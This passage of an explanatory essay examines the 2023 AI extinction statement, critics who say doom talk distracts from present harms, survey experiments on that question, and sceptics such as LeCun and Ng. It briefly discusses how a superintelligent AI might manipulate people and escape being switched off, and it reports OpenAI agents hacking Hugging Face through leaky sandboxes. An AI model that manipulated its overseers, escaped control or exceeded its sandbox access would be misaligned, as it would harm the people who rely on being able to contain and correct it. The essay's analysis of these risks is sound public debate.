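More than 350 people had signed by the day of the launch. Besides Hinton and Bengio, they included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig signed, along with philosophers, climate scientists, nuclear policy specialists and a former president of Estonia. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Neither LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, nor any of the company's leaders had signed. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak,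 the most famous signatories of the pause letter, were also missing, as Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*.

Unlike the pause letter, the new statement named extinction as a risk and proposed no measures, so Altman could sign it without committing OpenAI to anything. Signatories did not have to agree on how AI might cause extinction, how likely this was or who should prevent it.

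The statement's brevity also left room for embellishment. The center's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had agreed only that both risks should be a global priority, not that they were equally large. Wired's "Runaway AI" specified a cause that the statement had left open, since its wording would also cover extinction by people who used AI to make a weapon.

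### Why did company leaders sign?

Many critics suspected that the executives had other reasons for signing. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, and the person who warns about it appears responsible. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the companies were bluffing, in effect shouting "hold me back!" Critics also saw the warning as a distraction from present harms. In a tweet quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), Bender wrote that when "the AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'", people should pull off their masks as in Scooby-Doo.

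Some also suspected that companies hoped to shape the rules. Altman had told the Senate that month that government should intervene, and he supported licences for the makers of the most advanced models. A company of OpenAI's size could afford a licence more easily than a new competitor could. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that when the European Union proposed its own rules, Altman threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe, then partly withdrew the threat. This suggests that he was keener on regulation when he helped design it, but someone can sincerely want regulation and still think a particular law is bad.

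The usual reply is that most of the signatories had nothing to sell. They included more than 100 professors of AI, as well as climate scientists, who had no obvious reason to promote ChatGPT. Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who risked drawing attention away from his own cause, told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped it might address one of these challenges in time. The companies didn't start the statement either. Hendrycks's organisation first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, before it reached the big laboratories.

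This is a good reply to the charge that the whole statement was a publicity exercise. But it doesn't clear the executives, whose motives may have differed from the other signatories', and academia and industry overlap more than it suggests. The center's list gives Samuel Bowman's affiliation as New York University and Anthropic, and Elad Hazan's as Princeton and Google DeepMind. Hinton himself had spent ten years at Google. Still, even if OpenAI's leaders exaggerated the danger to impress investors, Hinton's argument about control could be right.

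The suspicion returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly backed him and added that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reported that many people saw this as either a blunder or "fear marketing" before the company went public. The warnings evidently did not deter investors, who bought the shares in November. But a company that wanted to advertise its power would be unlikely to have a senior researcher announce that it did not know how to control its product.

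## Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Will Knight thought talk of extinction might be crowding out present harms. In October 2023 he told the Carnegie Council that the past year had turned the debate about AI ethics upside down. Researchers who had long worried about bias and misinformation were "suddenly being pushed aside by people who are talking about long-term risks". The British government was about to hold an international summit on AI safety, and Knight expected much of it to deal with existential risk. He feared that problems for which people could hold companies to account would get less attention.

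Knight thought there was very little discussion of chatbots being used to persuade people. He saw no reason why a company couldn't use people's ratings, as OpenAI had for ChatGPT, to train a chatbot to sell a product or promote a political position.

Knight cautiously called the shift "a real problem potentially". His interviewer had just described talk of superhuman AI as "a major distraction", which made it easy for Knight to agree. He gave no figures, so his remarks show how the field looked to an experienced reporter but not how much attention anyone had lost.

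Knight also doubted the forecasts. People who see a machine do one thing well tend to imagine that it can do much more, as they did with Deep Blue, and he thought even researchers were "extrapolating massively" from ChatGPT. He had a hunch that a great deal was still missing and said that more data and computing power did not seem likely to supply it, but he "would not bet on that". He granted that nobody could disprove the more extreme dangers, such as a chatbot getting hold of nuclear codes.

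Knight claimed both that AI is unlikely to become powerful enough to threaten humanity and that talking about extinction does damage now. Critics of the warnings often treat these as one claim, but either could be true without the other. A warning about a real danger can still draw attention away from other problems, and a warning about an imaginary danger can be harmless.

### Is extinction plausible?

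Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, responded to the extinction statement within about a week. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter in his newsletter, he wrote that he didn't understand how AI could cause human extinction. He accepted that AI could cause bias, job losses and concentration of power, but expected it to do far more good than harm. He compared the warnings to old panics about elevators causing brain fever and recorded sound harming babies. Because he respected Hinton and Bengio, he promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who believed in the risk.

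Ng seems to have made up his mind before the end of the year. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he dismissed a new round of warnings that September as a PR wave meant to shape regulation, and that he had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023.

The comparison with past panics is rather weak. It shows that people often fear new technology for bad reasons, but as Ng acknowledged, this fear had "buy-in from prominent scientists". His stronger point is that people who predict extinction should be able to explain how it would happen.

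In June 2023, Hinton's fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He explained his reasons more fully in Seoul in October 2026, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI was not intelligent enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it only reproduced knowledge people already had. He added that developers could train language models not to give dangerous answers. He also argued that because AI improves gradually in many fields, an all-powerful system could not suddenly appear and take over.

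The last of these is the best argument, because the others mostly concern present systems, while Hinton and Bengio worry about future ones. If progress is gradual, people should have time to notice trouble and correct it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar argument, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligent system could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it control of resources, automate the economy and fail to switch it off, and at each point they could decide to stop.

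Swoboda and colleagues reply that checkpoints are not very reliable once such a system exists, because it might manipulate people into giving it what it needs. The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build it at all. They point out that the pause letter was an attempt to use a checkpoint. Someone reassured by LeCun's argument therefore has a reason to want the option of a pause, even though LeCun opposes slowing down.

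Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, makes a narrower objection. He expects superintelligence eventually, but argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that even a superintelligent system with a motive to take over would still have to find a way to kill everyone, and that he has never seen a convincing account of how it could. This is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than a takeover, though it does less to show that a takeover is unlikely.

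### Harm from the talk itself

Other critics cared less about how likely extinction was. Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects society. She thought the pause letter had missed that Google and Microsoft were in a position to dominate the American market, that large numbers of creative workers might lose their jobs, and that companies were exaggerating what their products could do. In remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, she said the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She also doubted the danger itself, and in July she called much of the discussion "more rhetoric than grounded analysis", according to the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023).

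Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2021 critique cited in the pause letter with Emily Bender, said the Future of Life Institute had reversed their argument. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* quotes her as saying that one of the biggest harms came from "CLAIMING that LLMs have 'human-competitive intelligence'". People who believe the claim are more likely to trust a model's answers or let it make decisions. If she is right, a warning that exaggerates what AI can do causes harm directly, even if it draws no attention away from present problems.

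Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reports that Bender also said nobody had developed a "digital mind" or was in the process of doing so. In a Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed harms that AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They accused AI companies of publishing poor research that draws regulators towards imaginary scenarios, citing OpenAI's technical reports on GPT-4 and a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "intelligence" in the model's output. They also criticised the voluntary commitments that companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 as toothless and too concerned with theoretical threats.

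Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the distraction argument in most detail. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed with the institute that misinformation, jobs and safety were among the main risks of AI, but said it had picked the wrong version of each:

- Instead of a flood of propaganda, they worried about careless use, and noted that CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles it had drafted with an automated tool.
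- Instead of the end of all jobs, they expected a shift of power from workers to companies, and mentioned workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT.
- Instead of a loss of control over civilisation, they feared hackers, who could already attack chatbots and might soon use an AI assistant to steal personal data or shut down systems.

They wrote that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources, but also that people did need to think about the long term. Narayanan even called the letter's questions "valid long-term concerns" in a tweet that Techdirt, a technology blog, quotes, while complaining that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention. (He called the same questions "nonsense" and "ridiculous" as well, so his view of their plausibility in 2023 is hard to pin down.)

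The two later became more openly sceptical about the danger. By 2025 they were describing AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and challenging the idea that it was an existential threat (Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They want governments to deal with specific threats such as cyberattacks and synthetic viruses. That often means better security in the physical world, such as disconnecting power plants from the internet, according to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*.

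### Weiss-Blatt on the press, and Levy's column

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, blamed journalists for spreading the alarm. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in Techdirt in April 2023, she wrote that she expected scaremongering from tabloids, but that prestigious outlets had begun to publish it too. Her examples were Yudkowsky's essay in TIME and a New York Times article by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who warned that AI might "master us".

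Harris had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for criticising social media. In March he gave an invited audience of leaders a lecture on how AI could wipe out humanity, and compared AI with nuclear weapons. Steven Levy wrote about the lecture in Wired. Weiss-Blatt's one-line summary of his column is that people should be thoughtful about introducing AI, but it is "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse". She had good reason to pick the most sceptical line, so it is not enough to judge the whole column by, but it does show that at least one prominent Wired writer was objecting to the apocalyptic tone in the same weeks as the magazine was reporting on the pause letter.

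Weiss-Blatt developed her criticism in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She argued that fear attracts readers, and quoted a Guardian writer who said his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on best cases. She also asked journalists to tell readers who pays for the warnings. She wrote that three wealthy donors had funded hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk, and that the Future of Life Institute had received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

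Readers should know about the money, but they can't judge from it whether the warnings are true. The same rule would have to apply to sceptics such as LeCun, who worked for Meta in 2023 and was building his own AI company by 2026.

Knight was among the journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed. "There's just no way of knowing a lot of this stuff," he told her. He recalled Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying that anybody who claimed to know what AI would do was wrong. This fits what Knight told the Carnegie Council. He was uncertain about the risk of extinction but did not dismiss it for that reason.

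### Do extinction stories make people care less about present harms?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

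Participants were in four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts on a single topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

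| Effect of the extinction headlines on | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
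| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they were testing many hypotheses at once, which makes a few false positives likely.

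If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, ratings for those harms should have gone down. The only drop came in May, when people who had read the extinction headlines expected immediate harms to have less impact, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That result deserves some weight, though the larger experiment in June found no such drop. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

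Some people have read too much into the experiments. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the participants read five headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage. By 2024 many participants, including those in the control group, had probably already come across extinction warnings. Rating scales also allow people to be very worried about everything, while newspapers have limited space on their front pages. Hoes was more careful, and said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

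Warnings of extinction may not be very effective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about existential risk had not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The paper predates the wave of warnings in September 2026, when one post about extinction risk by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger reached 37.2 million views. Later that month Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, complained that such talk was fine as science fiction but very harmful as "the dominant discourse" (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

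### Did governments lose interest in present harms?

Myers West and Knight were mainly worried about regulators, so public concern is only part of the question. A survey can't show which laws a government would have passed if its officials had spent their time differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise says that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

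Swoboda and colleagues looked at what governments did. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Britain's summit emphasised existential risk, as Knight had expected. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus is natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit deals with global warming before local air pollution. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", although they accept there may be some trade-offs.

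One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they have a stake in the answer. Their evidence is still useful because anyone can check the laws. It rules out the claim that governments stopped dealing with present harms, but governments might have done more without the talk of extinction, and nobody seems to have found a good way to measure that.

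Knight's account suggests a different explanation for weak rules. He told the Carnegie Council that much of the regulation felt "like theater", because the American government saw AI as a source of economic and military advantage and had little interest in restraining it. If so, rules on bias and privacy would have faced similar resistance even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Marcus thinks that years of doomer talk also made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. *Nature* made a similar argument in a June 2023 editorial, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and makes countries compete. Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT both excited investors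 and frightened people, so funding and fear would have risen together anyway.

The most common reply to the distraction argument is that people can worry about both extinction and present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why anyone should have to choose. According to Popular Science, Dan Hendrycks said it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. This is true, but it doesn't answer a critic who says that regulators have limited time.

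The same measures can often help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that Gebru, Bender and their co-authors agreed with the institute on watermarks, which they had proposed themselves. They also wanted transparency and accountability, while the institute wanted audits and legal liability. An auditor who can inspect a model for bias is also better placed to notice that it deceives its users. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a society in which people no longer trust any information would probably handle a pandemic badly.

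The overlap is incomplete, though. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that removing biased and toxic text from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover. The sharper conflict is over openness. If powerful models are dangerous in the wrong hands, it makes sense to restrict access to them. Narayanan and Kapoor feared this result because outside researchers need access to find security flaws. Knight was also uneasy about companies that claimed to have the most powerful technology in history but would not let anybody examine it. Giving independent auditors access would address part of this concern, but it wouldn't satisfy people who want anyone to be able to study a model.

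### Knight's hunch three years later

AI progressed much faster than Knight had guessed. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof eight days later, with a computer-checked version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

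Mathematics and software are the two fields that LeCun exempted when he said that AI only reproduces human knowledge. They are big exemptions, particularly software, which companies use to build the next AI systems. Knight made a narrower point, doubting that more data and computing power would be enough. He may still be right, because these results don't show how much of the companies' progress came from scale and how much from new methods. But the sceptics can no longer rely on the idea that language models are too limited to matter.

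However, a mathematical proof is very weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because the model was working on a problem people wanted it to solve. For AI to destroy humanity, a system would also have to pursue something people did not want, escape attempts to stop it, and be both able and inclined to kill everyone. Greater ability makes some of these steps easier, but it doesn't make a system inclined to take them.

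OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about the incident. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed OpenAI for "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software.

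Hinton could accept most of this description. He argues that a system may take steps nobody wanted while pursuing the goal it was given, which doesn't require it to rebel. The disagreement is about whether people will manage to contain such systems every time. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a general version of LeCun's position, that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so reducing those failings is enough. They object that people may be unable to reduce them enough, and might get only one chance with a superintelligent system.

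In Seoul, LeCun said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't favour leaving AI companies alone, because aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before their planes can carry passengers, and independent investigators examine serious accidents. The pause letter had called for similar oversight of AI.
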